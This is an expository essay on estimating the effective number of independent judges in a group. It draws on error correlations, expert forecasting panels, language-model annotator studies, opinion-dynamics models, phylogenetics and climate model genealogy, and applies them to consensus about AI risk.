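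Even a complete count of the readers who accepted an argument doesn't reveal an invisible flaw. In the example where two thirds of flaws are invisible, learning that 800 out of 1,000 careful readers accepted the argument would leave the ratio at 1.5. If only 200 had accepted it, the count would show that the argument was unsound, so a full count is most useful when few readers accept.

### How much an AI risk argument resembles a proof

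The member's comparison with mathematics is good in one respect, because one reader who finds a gap in a proof can show it to the others. The group misses a mistake only if every reader misses it. Even if each reader has only a 1% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that a thousand independent readers all miss it is about 0.004%. Their finding nothing therefore favors the proof being correct by a likelihood ratio of about 23,000.

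The critic's worry applies to proofs too. If one in ten flawed proofs contains a mistake that nobody with the usual training could see, the ratio falls from 23,000 to 10.

People who check an argument can miss most of its errors. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise*, an annotated collection of writing about experts, describes a *BMJ* study in which researchers planted eight errors in a medical paper and sent it to reviewers. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and many found none. Several such reviewers could still protect a journal well, but only if they overlooked different errors.

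Readers who differ from one another are less likely to overlook the same errors. Suppose an unsound argument has one flaw, which is equally likely to concern machine learning, economics or philosophy. A specialist notices 90% of flaws in her own field and none elsewhere, and she accepts an argument unless she notices a flaw. Three philosophers are then about 1.5 times as likely to all accept a sound argument as an unsound one, and even a thousand philosophers would not raise that ratio above 1.5. With one specialist from each field, the ratio is 10. Barnett makes the same point about people with complementary skills, whose agreement can be worth more than that of independent judges. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, likewise compares ten identical experts to one person who checks the same evidence ten times.

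Dependence between readers doesn't always make their agreement weaker evidence. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more autonomously. Wright found that the proof assumes more and less dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. More dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. If we instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the more dependent group's agreement is more reliable.

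Dependence between readers can also make their agreement stronger evidence, as when a proof is so clear that everyone who checks it accepts it. Suppose half of sound arguments are this clear, and each reader independently has a 60% chance of accepting any other argument, sound or unsound. Each reader then accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Ten acceptances favor soundness by a ratio of about 83, compared with 18 if readers judged every argument independently at those same rates.

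An AI risk argument is most like a proof when its author states each premise and defines her terms, so that a reader can identify exactly which step fails. If a step makes a prediction about existing systems, people can also test it experimentally, and a failed test should persuade even those who liked the argument.

Other parts of the case for AI risk are much less like a proof. Critics and supporters can examine the same objection and still disagree about whether it succeeds, so one reader who finds a flaw may not convince the rest. The case also depends on premises about machines that nobody has built. Suppose an outsider sees a 50% chance that the conclusion follows from the premises and an independent 50% chance that the premises are true. He should give the argument a 25% chance of being sound. If a thousand readers convinced him that the logic was correct, he should raise that only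 to 50%, because checking the logic doesn't test the premises.

A proof also has to cover every case, and mathematicians know how to check that it does. Nobody has a complete list of the ways advanced AI could develop, so readers can't check an AI risk argument for omissions in the same way.

The member's checking therefore adds most where the argument is explicit, and the critic is closer to the truth about premises and omissions. How many judges the checking adds overall depends on acceptance rates, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Philosophers debating majorities in their own subject have had the same difficulty. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, neither side had estimated how much dependence reduces a group's competence.

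## Measuring the number from track records

An analyst can estimate an effective number of judges from forecasters' past errors on resolved questions, whose answers are now known. Philosophers have no such answers against which to check their majorities.

### From answers to a correlation matrix

The analyst collects many judges' answers to the same resolved questions and subtracts the correct answer from each to get the judge's error. She computes the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. She then arranges the correlations in a square table called the correlation matrix and reduces the matrix to one number.

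Suppose three judges answered five questions and made these errors:

| Question | A's error | B's error | C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

Each judge's errors average zero and their squares add up to 10. The correlation between two judges is therefore the sum of the products of their errors, divided by 10. For A and B this is (4 + 4 − 1)/10, or 0.7. C has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, so the matrix is

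$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.7&0.2\\0.7&1&0.2\\0.2&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

### Three ways to reduce the matrix to one number

The simplest method is to put the mean pairwise correlation, ρ̄, into the averaging formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ̄]. Here ρ̄ is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.37, so the three judges are worth 1.73 independent ones. The table of errors gives the same number. Each judge has a mean squared error of 2, the average of the three has one of 1.156, and 2/1.156 is 1.73.

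A second method uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λmax. To see what this is, suppose the analyst rescales each judge's errors to a variance of 1 and adds them up with weights of her choice, whose squares must sum to 1. The largest variance she can produce is λmax. It is 1 if the judges are independent and n if they are identical, so a natural effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

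In the example, the variance is largest when A, B and C have weights in the ratio 2:2:1. It is then 1.8, so the effective number is 3/1.8, or about 1.67. This method never gives a higher effective number than the mean correlation does, because the largest variance is at least as large as the variance with equal weights.

The third method uses all the eigenvalues. A matrix for n judges has n of them, which add up to n, and each is the variance of a separate pattern of error. In the example they are 1.8 for all three judges erring the same way, 0.9 for A and B erring one way while C errs the other, and 0.3 for A and B erring in opposite directions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over these patterns:

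$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda\right)^2}{\sum\lambda^2}$$

The effective number for the three judges is 9/(3.24 + 0.81 + 0.09), or 2.17. It equals the number of judges, n, when every pattern has the same variance, and 1 when a single pattern accounts for all the variance.

The participation ratio also equals n/[1 + (n − 1)q], where q is the mean of the *squared* correlations. Squaring shrinks any correlation between 0 and 1, so this method usually gives the highest number.

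| Method | The three judges | A very large group, every ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 1.73 | 2 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.67 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.17 | 4 |

### Hard questions and unlucky outcomes

Judges who share no sources can still have correlated errors if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each judge gets 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and that the judges' errors are independent within each group. An analyst who mixes the two groups will find an error correlation of 0.19, because a question that one judge misses is probably hard, so the others are more likely to miss it too. The effective number of judges could then not exceed 5.25, however many judges there were.

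That ceiling is correct for someone who will pool votes on the same mix of questions. But it isn't evidence that the judges share sources, and it would disappear if the test contained only hard questions.

This problem affects numerical forecasts less. If hard questions make everyone's errors larger, but each judge is as likely to be too high as too low, the product of two judges' errors still averages zero.

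When judges give probabilities for single events, luck inflates the correlation between their errors more than question difficulty does. Suppose each of many events has a 30% chance of happening, and each judge's estimate of that chance is off by about 10 percentage points, independently of the others. Scored against what happened, everyone looks about 70 points too low when an event occurs and about 30 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.95, even though they share no mistake about the chance. The whole group is therefore worth barely more than one judge for predicting the outcomes, but every member counts in full for estimating the chance, which is what an outsider usually wants to know about AI catastrophe.

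Mistakes in the answer key also appear in every judge's error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the answers of 32 language models with those of 100 people. Using only five of those people as the reference lowered the effective number derived from the participation ratio from 4.24 to 3.35, although the models' answers were the same.

A permutation test can check whether difficulty explains a correlation. Kohli sorted his 1,000 items into three groups by how much human annotators had disagreed about them. Within each group, he shuffled each model's errors among the items. This keeps every model's error rate and the differences in difficulty between groups, but breaks any other connection between the models. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.060 and never reached the 0.391 he had observed.

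Three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty, since items within a group still differ. With ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy, up from 6.8% with three. Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models. If every model fails on a sentence that people find easy, an analyst could call the sentence hard for models or call the failure a shared error, and the test can't show which description is right.

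### How many questions it takes

The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of questions than on the number of judges, because even a thousand judges provide only one observation of the shared error on each question.

Suppose a very large group has a true error correlation of 0.3, and therefore an effective number of 3.3. If its shared errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of estimates will fall in these ranges:

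| Resolved questions | Estimated effective number |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 to 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 to 4.6 |
| 200 | 2.9 to 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 to 3.6 |

Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. With all 1,000 items, it was 2.18, with a 95% range of 2.07 to 2.31. That range accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of models, and nine other models might have given a different number.

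Having few questions biases the two eigenvalue methods downward, as well as adding noise. With 20 questions, two unrelated judges will typically show a correlation of about 0.23 in one direction or the other by chance. These chance correlations cancel in a mean, but squaring makes them all positive. For 100 independent judges and 20 questions, the participation ratio would be about 16 and the largest-eigenvalue method would give about 10. Anyone who applied these methods to a forum with many members and few resolved questions would find dependence whether or not it existed.

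Li and colleagues corrected for this bias by calculating the participation ratio that independent judges would have had on the same items. With 1,000 items, the correction changed their main results by about 1% or less.

Ranking groups can take more data than measuring one group. Li and colleagues split their items into two halves of 500 and ranked thousands of panels by participation ratio in each half. On one task, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher at the reported panel sizes. On another, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.55, so which panel looked most diverse depended heavily on which 500 items they used.

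### Economic forecasters

The four econometric models that Clemen and Winkler studied came from Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics, Data Resources and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They forecast growth in nominal and real gross national product from one to four quarters ahead. With eight kinds of forecast and six pairs of models, there are 48 error correlations, each based on 45 or 46 quarters.

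The 48 correlations average 0.90. By the mean-correlation method, the four models were worth between 1.04 and 1.12 independent ones, depending on the kind of forecast. The accuracy of their average is consistent with this. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the models had a mean squared error of 20.1 on the test quarters, compared with 18.2 for their plain average. The ratio is 1.11, close to the 1.12 calculated from the correlations.

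The mean correlation rose from 0.86 for forecasts one quarter ahead to 0.94 for three quarters ahead. A likely reason is that a longer forecast leaves more time for surprises, such as an unforeseen recession, which makes every forecast too high. Some of the 0.90 therefore probably comes from bad luck that even forecasters with unrelated methods would have shared.

These were models rather than individual people, but Diebold and colleagues fitted the correlation of about 0.8 to a survey of professional forecasters.

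### Expert panels with known outcomes

The widest evidence on human experts comes from Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), which analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities in the experts' own fields. For each quantity, an expert gave a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The true values were known or became known later.

The quantities had very different units. In a panel on volcanoes, an eruption's volume in cubic metres is a far larger number than the weekly growth of the dome in metres, so raw errors on the first question would outweigh those on the second. Cooke instead recorded where the true value fell within each expert's own probability distribution. A true value at the 95th percentile means the expert guessed far too low, whatever the units.

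On this scale, the mean correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, the average panel of 17 experts would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. The average panel answered only about 15 questions, too few for a reliable figure from a single panel, so the average over all 40 panels is more useful.

Shared sources may not account for all of the 0.39. Cooke tested for independence by asking how often experts would err in the same direction if each had the same chance of being too high on every question. In a panel on carbon dioxide emissions, eight of the ten experts agreed with their colleagues at rates outside the range this predicts. But some true values surprise everyone, and Cooke's test, unlike Kohli's, doesn't allow for that.

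The experts were less alike in their uncertainty than in their middle estimates. Whether one expert's 90% range contained the true value was only weakly related to whether another's did. A panel can therefore have a low effective number of judges for its middle estimates and a higher one for its ranges.

When Cooke measured errors as a percentage of the true value, the average of a panel's middle estimates was barely better than an expert picked at random, even though an effective number of 2.3 suggests that averaging should cut the experts' squared error by more than half. This happened because a few errors were enormous. For example, if nine experts are exactly right and a tenth is 1,000% too high, the median of their estimates is exactly right, but the average is 100% too high, which is also the expected error of an expert picked at random.

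How a panel pooled its forecasts mattered far more than its size. In an earlier study of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that averages of the experts' median estimates missed by a mean of 1,472 times the true value. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it further, to 2.2 times.

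Agreement among experts was a poor guide to quality in Cooke's panels. When a panel's experts more often erred in the same direction, their probabilities tended to be less accurate, but their average estimates tended to have smaller percentage errors.

A single person can also produce several forecasts by using several methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, compared this with asking several people, on a task that involved estimating correlations. Adding methods and adding experts both improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. One would expect this if a person makes the same mistakes across methods.

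### Nine models, 32 models and 100 people

The most detailed measurements come from language models, because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. Kohli repeated his measurement on two more tasks that had 100 human labels per item, and his nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99. Rewording the instructions for the original task hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their mean correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

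For human annotators on the same three labelled tasks, Kohli reports effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice those of the models. But for each item he drew ten of the 100 labels at random, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than following individual people from one item to the next.

Labels drawn this way are independent for any given item, so they can be correlated only because some items are harder than others. The method would not detect two annotators who always misread the same kind of sentence. It would also not detect a mistake that most of the 100 people made, because their majority defines the right answer. On the main task, Kohli's human figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.08, close to the 0.06 that difficulty alone produced among the models. His figures are probably upper limits on how independent the annotators were.

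Li and colleagues used the same three tasks with 32 models from ten companies. They also tested a partly different panel of 32 on whether online comments were toxic. For each panel they calculated three effective numbers:

| Task | Mean correlation of right/wrong errors | Closeness to human vote shares | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
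| The same, with other sentences | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| Which of two explanations is better | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

The first column uses the same method as Kohli. By this measure, 32 models were worth no more than his nine.

The second column takes into account that people disagree about many items. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. Li and colleagues ask how many randomly chosen people would match these shares as closely as the panel does. The squared distance between one random person's vote and the shares averages 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54, and for m people it averages 0.54/m. If all 32 models chose the first label, the panel's squared distance from the shares would be 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.26. The panel would then be equivalent to 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1 people, and adding more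 models that gave the same answer would not change this.

The third column applies the participation ratio to the differences between the models' answers and the human shares. It differs from the first column in both the formula and the definition of error. On the first task, changing only the definition of error raises the effective number from 1.97 to 2.20, while changing only the formula raises it to 3.54. Most of the gap between the two columns therefore comes from squaring the correlations.

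Squaring a correlation also removes its sign, although the accuracy of an average depends on it. Li and colleagues show this with two panels of four judges. Each panel consists of two pairs, with no correlation between the pairs. The members of a pair always make the same errors in the first panel and opposite errors in the second. Both panels have a participation ratio of 2, but the second panel's errors cancel, so its average is always right.

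The participation ratio can mislead even when no correlation is negative. Suppose we replace the first panel, two pairs of identical judges, with four judges whose correlations with one another are all 0.5. The participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.29 because no judge is now a perfect copy of another. But the mean correlation also rises, from 0.33 to 0.5, so the panel's effective number for averaging falls from 2 to 1.6 and the squared error of its average grows by 25%.

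Someone averaging a group's forecasts should therefore use the mean correlation, as long as the members are about equally accurate. The participation ratio describes how many separate patterns of error the group contains, which can help in choosing its members. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps raised the panel's participation ratio by 25% to 56%. They also made its majority vote more accurate by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, though Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items.

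### Applying the methods to people

The figures for language models don't apply to people. Cooke's experts and Kohli's models happen to have the same mean correlation, 0.39, but the experts' figure comes from numerical forecasts and the models' figure comes from right and wrong labels.

The model studies give a reason not to assume that judges with separate affiliations are independent. Kohli found a mean correlation of 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Human forecasters at rival organisations could likewise share most of their errors.

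Every model in these studies answered nearly every item, but people choose which questions to forecast. Two forum members may share only a few resolved questions, and each may share a different few with a third member. Correlations calculated from different questions may be inconsistent with each other. If A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with C, their correlation with each other cannot be −0.5, but an analyst who calculated each figure from different questions could still get all three. The correlation matrix would then have an eigenvalue of −0.55, which is impossible because its eigenvalues are variances. Using only questions that everyone answered avoids this problem but may leave very few questions.

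The models answered separately, while forecasters can see one another's numbers and revise their own. A forecast made the day before a question resolves also draws on more news than one made a year earlier, so an analyst should compare forecasts from the same date. The errors will still reflect the influence of forecasters on one another. This is appropriate for judging the group's current opinion, but not for finding out how independent its members were at the start.

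The effective number can also vary between kinds of question within a single task. For Kohli's models, it was 1.85 on sentence pairs that contradicted each other, 2.40 on pairs that neither contradicted nor followed from each other, and 2.67 on the items that people found easiest. None of the resolved questions about AI concerns a catastrophe, so an effective number calculated from them may not apply to the question of whether AI will cause one.

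## Estimating the number from who learned from whom

An analyst can find out who learned from whom even when nobody knows the outcomes. People tend to pick up mistakes along with the ideas that contain them, so a record of who influenced whom indicates how much error a group's members are likely to share. Estimating the effective number of judges from that record requires a model of how opinions spread.

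### Repeated averaging

The usual model comes from a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person starts with an opinion and divides his attention among the people he listens to, usually including himself. In each round, everyone replaces his opinion with the average of the opinions he listens to, weighted by attention, and the weights never change.

Suppose an author puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21%, and her two readers put it at 7% and 14%. She gives 80% weight to her own opinion and 10% to each reader's. Each reader gives equal weight to her opinion and his own.

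| Round | Author | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 14.0% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| Long run | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The final 18% is 5/7 of the author's starting opinion plus 1/7 of each reader's. These fractions are the influence weights, the share each person's starting opinion has in the final one. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) explains that a person's influence weight is the sum of her listeners' influence weights, each multiplied by the share of attention the listener gives her. For the author, that is 0.8 × 5/7 from herself and 0.5 × 1/7 from each reader, which again adds up to 5/7. Being heard by influential people therefore adds more to a person's influence than being heard by others. Google's PageRank system uses a related measure to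 rank web pages.

The error of the final opinion is the sum of everyone's starting errors, each multiplied by that person's influence weight sᵢ. If the starting errors are independent and all have variance σ², the final error has variance σ²Σsᵢ². The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m, so the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For the author and her two readers, this is 49/27, or about 1.8.

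In a larger group, one author might have an influence weight of 0.4, two others 0.2 each, and twenty readers 0.01 each. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.002 = 0.242, so the 23 people count as about 4.1 independent judges. If 2,000 readers instead of twenty shared the combined weight of 0.2, the number would rise only to 4.2. Moving half of the leading author's weight to the twenty readers would raise the number to 7.8.

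Each of these judges is as accurate as one member was before the discussion. After the discussion everyone holds the same opinion, so the error correlation is 1, and the averaging formula would count the group as one judge. The two figures differ because the formula compares the group with judges as accurate as its members are now, and each member's opinion now includes what the others contributed.

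The figure of 4.1 also depends on the assumptions about starting errors. If the three authors' starting errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the number would fall to 2.3. If the leading author's typical starting error were half as large as everyone else's, the group would be equivalent to 8.2 independent judges as good as the others, because concentrating attention on one author does less harm when that author is more accurate.

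Many members of the AI risk community presumably had no opinion about AI risk until they read about it. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to include such people. In the extended model, an informed person's influence depends on how many people adopt her opinion and how well connected they are. The final opinion may reflect only a fraction of the information the group had. If 20 of 1,000 members formed their own opinions and the rest adopted one of those, the group counts as at most 20 independent judges.

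### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson asked when DeGroot's process leads a growing group to the truth, assuming that starting errors are independent and average zero. They found that the final opinion converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero as the group grows.

The largest weight alone sets upper and lower limits on the effective number. If the largest weight is s, the sum of squares is at least s² and at most s, so its reciprocal, the effective number, lies between 1/s and 1/s². If the leading author has a weight of 0.4, for example, the group is worth between 2.5 and 6.25 judges.

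An author can keep a large weight even if she listens to her readers. Suppose she divides her attention equally among all of them and herself, while each reader gives half his attention to her and half to himself. When attention is mutual and equally divided like this, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, counting herself. With 1,000 readers, that number is 1,001 for the author and two for each reader, for a total of 3,001, so she has about a third of the influence. Her share stays near a third however many more readers join, and the group never counts as more than nine judges.

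Golub and Jackson also prove that no society reaches the truth if it contains a prominent group, meaning a group of limited size to which everyone else always gives at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through other people. The people who wrote the founding texts would be such a group if every new member kept giving them that minimum share, even indirectly.

Unlike its author, a text never changes in response to its readers. If readers give 5% of their attention in every round to one fixed text and the rest to one another, the influence of their own starting opinions shrinks to a tenth after 45 rounds, and in the long run everyone agrees with the text. Taken literally, this would mean that any community with a single founding text counts as one judge. But the model assumes that readers keep returning to the text and never go back to their own evidence. People who read a book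 once and then run experiments for ten years would depend on it much less.

### Family trees of ideas

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem with species. Two kinds of orchid may both have large flowers only because they inherited them from one ancestor, in which case they aren't two independent pieces of evidence about what makes flowers large. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, worked out how many independent species would provide as much information about a trait of the common ancestor as the related species in a family tree.

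In her model, a trait changes at random along each branch, and the variance of the change is proportional to the branch's length. Lineages change independently after they split. The covariance between two living species is therefore proportional to the length of the path they share, from the root of the tree to the point where they split. If all species are equally far from the root, the correlation between two species is the fraction of the path from the root to the present that they share.

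The same model can describe texts and readers, with the truth at the root. Each founding text differs from the truth by some error. Readers and later essays inherit that error and add their own, so two readers' errors are correlated in proportion to the ancestry they share.

A small example tree has two founding texts, A and B. Two essays are based on A, and each has two readers. B has two direct readers.

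| Step | Error variance added |
|---|---|
| From the truth to text A or text B | 0.5 |
| From text A to each essay | 0.3 |
| From an essay to each of its readers | 0.2 |
| From text B to each of its readers | 0.5 |

Each reader's error has a total variance of 1. Errors correlate at 0.8 between two readers of the same essay, at 0.5 between a reader of one essay and a reader of the other, and also at 0.5 between the two readers of B. They have zero correlation between readers on different sides of the tree.

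Ané calculates the effective sample size using the best possible weights for each species. For this tree, the average of the four readers on A's side has a variance of 0.7 and the average of the two on B's side has a variance of 0.75. The effective number is 1/0.7 + 1/0.75, or 2.76.

| Tree | Best weights | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| The original six readers | 2.76 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 more readers of each essay | 2.87 | 1.54 |
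| One more reader, who read a third, unrelated text | 3.76 | 3.22 |

Adding 2,000 readers at the tips of the tree raises the effective number of judges by about a tenth, while adding one reader from a new branch raises it by one. But if the analyst takes a plain average, adding the 2,000 readers lowers the effective number, because they outweigh the two readers of B.

Ané proved that the effective sample size cannot exceed kT/t, where k is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest one, and T is the distance from the root to the tips. In the example, this limit is 2 × 1/0.5, or 4. Everything the readers inherit has passed through the two founding texts, so the readers together can't provide more information about the truth than the texts do. The effective sample size can grow without limit only if new branches keep starting ever closer to the root.

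Real family trees have surprisingly small effective sample sizes. Ané found that 25 plant species gave as much information about the flower size of their common ancestor as 5.54 independent species would. For a tree of 49 mammals, the effective number was 6.11. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly the maximum. An interviewer who knew the family tree of AI risk arguments could similarly do well with a few people from early branches. According to *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), species count in full only when the tree is a star, in which every lineage leaves the root separately, and in extreme cases the effective number is one.

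More readers do help with some questions. Ané showed that a large sample gives a precise estimate of how two traits change together, even when the ancestor's traits remain uncertain, because each pair of close relatives provides new evidence. A survey of thousands of community members could therefore show fairly precisely whether those who expect faster AI progress also expect more danger, but it would be much weaker evidence about whose expectations are right.

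The comparison with species is imperfect because a species has one parent lineage, whereas a person may have read both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Someone who gives each text half the weight inherits half of each text's error, so her errors are correlated with those of Yudkowsky's readers and those of Bostrom's. An analyst can still calculate the covariances, but the diagram of who learned from whom is no longer a tree. Ané also assumes the tree is known exactly. Biologists reconstruct it from plentiful genetic data, while readers may not remember where they first met an argument.

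### Climate models that share code

Climate modelling is the best-developed real case, because researchers can compare what models inherited with the errors they make. PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a brief from a Canadian climate research consortium, explains that several models may use the same ocean or atmosphere component. Modelling groups sometimes share the code directly and sometimes recreate a component from another group's published results.

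These relationships show in the models' behaviour. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was, and the groups recovered many known relationships. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. A follow-up on the next generation of models, also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and that ideas and code had passed between some models.

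*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated how many independent models 24 leading climate models were equivalent to. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, it mapped the errors in each model's simulation of the average climate from 1979 to 1999 by comparing the simulation with observations.

The maps looked alike, and for rainfall even the least typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error of all the models. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern to see what similarity remained. The 24 models were then equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones by the participation ratio, the eigenvalue measure from the previous section, and about 9 by a second method. Estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to about 15.

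With the common pattern left in, the participation ratio fell to between three and four. This figure is more relevant to anyone who averages the models, since averaging doesn't remove an error they all make. It may still be too high, because the mean correlation between pairs of models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, which the averaging formula converts to 1.6 to 4.3 independent models.

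Pennell and Reichler found that the similarity extended across all the models, not just those from the same centre, so a family tree of the code would have missed much of it. They suggest that modellers build in similar ways, for example by using similar resolutions and numerical methods. For the same reason, an effective number for the AI risk community based only on who read whom could be too high.

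Later researchers have tried to correct averages of climate models for shared descent. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) addressed the problem in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, and Kuma et al. (2022) traced the models' code in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*. According to the science magazine Eos, the genealogy covers 167 models and can help researchers avoid giving some codes too much weight. If six versions of one model project 5 degrees of warming and two unrelated models project 3, the plain average is 4.5 degrees. Counting the six versions as one model lowers it to 3.7.

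Correcting for descent doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than all of them together. A family of related models may be large because other groups copied a good one, in which case giving the family less weight would make the forecast less accurate.

### Shared ancestry without shared error

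Pennell and Reichler's data suggest that shared ancestry matters in climate models. After they removed the common pattern, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code. They acknowledge that two models can share code and still behave differently. The climate is highly nonlinear and simulations run for a long time, so small differences in code might grow into large differences in results.

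The objection is stronger for people. Ané's model assumes that descendants add errors to what they inherit and never correct it, but readers can find a mistake in a text and reject it. Some of Yudkowsky's critics learned the subject from him. A tree that recorded only what they had read would place them beside his supporters, even though the critics might err in the opposite direction.

How much this matters depends on how much of a text's error its readers keep. In the small tree above, each founding text contributes half of a reader's error variance, and the ceiling is 4. Suppose readers instead correct half of the error in what they read. The inherited variance then falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. If readers' private errors grow enough to keep their overall accuracy the same, the ceiling rises from 4 to 16, even though the reading history hasn't changed.

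A genealogy therefore shows which people could share errors, but measuring how much their errors overlap requires other evidence. For climate models, that evidence comes from observed weather. For readers of AI risk arguments, it would have to come from resolved questions on related subjects, or from tests of how often readers catch mistakes in a text.

### Whether people trace sources for themselves

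All this matters more because people don't seem to allow for repetition when they hear the same claim from several others. DeGroot's model assumes that they don't, and most of the experimental evidence supports this assumption.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran five experiments with 240 American adults each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

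The table shows how far the four optimistic articles raised the average rating above that of the third group.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, after a question about who the sources were | +14 | +11 |
| Japan again, only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
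| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, the two columns did not differ significantly. Participants could usually pick out the cited sources from a list, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. The fourth experiment is less clear. Only half of its participants had said that separate sources were more believable, so a six-point gap could be real without being statistically significant. In the third experiment, participants discounted the repeated source somewhat once Yousif and colleagues excluded the most extreme ratings.

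The exception was the bear story, where participants believed four articles little more than a single article when all four cited one student who claimed to have seen the bear. Anyone present could have seen a bear, whereas predicting an economy takes judgment. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people are most easily misled about things that are hard to know. Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe is much more like predicting an economy than seeing a bear.

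Participants may have had a reason to trust the repeated expert, since the four journalists who all chose him might have checked that he was good. Their choice would then be evidence of the limited kind that Coady describes. The student essays made this less plausible but didn't rule it out, since students might have picked the most convincing source.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) excluded this explanation by using computers as the sources. The subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for better estimates. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased signal. Half the subjects saw all four signals. The other half saw computer A's signal and the average of that signal with each of the remaining three.

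In one task the container held 10 items and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these signals directly. The second group saw the 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover each hidden signal by doubling the average and subtracting 12, and all of them had shown beforehand that they understood how the averages worked. Averaging the four messages they saw gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups differed significantly in the direction of double counting.

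Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the repetition, to 1, for someone who ignored it. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. The median was 0.68 for subjects who saw the averages, and tripling the payments lowered it only to 0.65.

These scores can be converted into influence weights. Averaging the four messages gives computer A a weight of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125, so the four independent signals are worth 2.3 independent judges. At the median score of 0.68, they are worth about 3. The subjects had the information of four judges but lost about a quarter of it by counting one of them too often.

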